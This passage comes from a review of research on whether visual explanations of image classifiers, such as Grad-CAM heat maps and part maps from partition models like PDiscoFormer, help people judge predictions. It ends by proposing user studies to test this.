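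Other evidence suggests that neatness alone does not make a heat map persuasive. Kim and colleagues measured how well each Grad-CAM heat map covered the object and found almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the prediction. But participants were slightly worse at picking the right answer for everyday objects when they also saw the class names. The researchers suggest that the names may have led participants to favour maps that neatly covered the named object. Neatness may therefore matter more when people know what they are supposed to see, as users of a bird classifier normally do.

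Bogani and colleagues' results are also evidence that explanations don't always make people more trusting. Concepts made participants less likely to accept wrong answers about the emails, and participants may have trusted the model less when it detected concepts incorrectly, which is how explanations should work.

Reviews of the wider literature report mixed results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes several experiments in which explanations failed to improve people's performance, and notes that results are often inconsistent across measures of trust, understanding and accuracy. In one experiment with 72 participants, people's trust followed the AI's confidence scores but their decisions got no better. Critics fear that explanations have the same effect. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises an experiment with tables and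 texts in which showing people similar examples improved their accuracy on both, while a saliency explanation did not. IsoPartFormer, which shows each part beside the same part in training images, might have a similar advantage over a part map alone, but this is a guess from a very different kind of data.

The worry about tidy maps is plausible but unproven. It seems most serious for explanations that give people little to check, such as part maps without scores or examples.

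### What remains untested for partition models

Researchers have done almost no human studies of partition models that learn from class labels, so there is too little evidence to say whether people recognise these models' parts or whether the part scores help them judge a prediction.

DisParQ's results can't fill this gap. DisParQ borrows several of PDiscoFormer's training losses but has far more concepts, and a concept that covers only one kind of wheel is probably easier to recognise than one of eight parts shared by every object in a dataset. PDiscoFormer's parts match the annotated bird parts better than DisParQ's concepts do, so people might also find them easier to match. But on birds, participants rated DisParQ's concepts as clearly more consistent than PIP-Net's and were hardly better at finding them, so a better result on one measure may not mean a better result on another.

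Van der Klis and colleagues' expectation that people can easily assign a meaning to each part after looking at a few images is therefore still untested, although a simple study could test it. Researchers could show people ten photographs coloured by PDiscoFormer, ask them to name each of the eight parts, and count how often the names agree. If most people call part 3 "head", the researchers could then show them new photographs with part 3 coloured in the wrong place and see whether anyone notices. This would test whether the maps can warn people in the way van der Klis and colleagues hoped.

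Testing whether the explanations help people make decisions would require a design closer to Bogani and colleagues'. One group would classify birds without help, a second would see PDiscoFormer's answer, a third would also see the part map, and a fourth would see the map with the part scores. Comparing the second and third groups on photographs the model misclassifies would show whether the map makes people more likely to catch the model's errors or to accept them.
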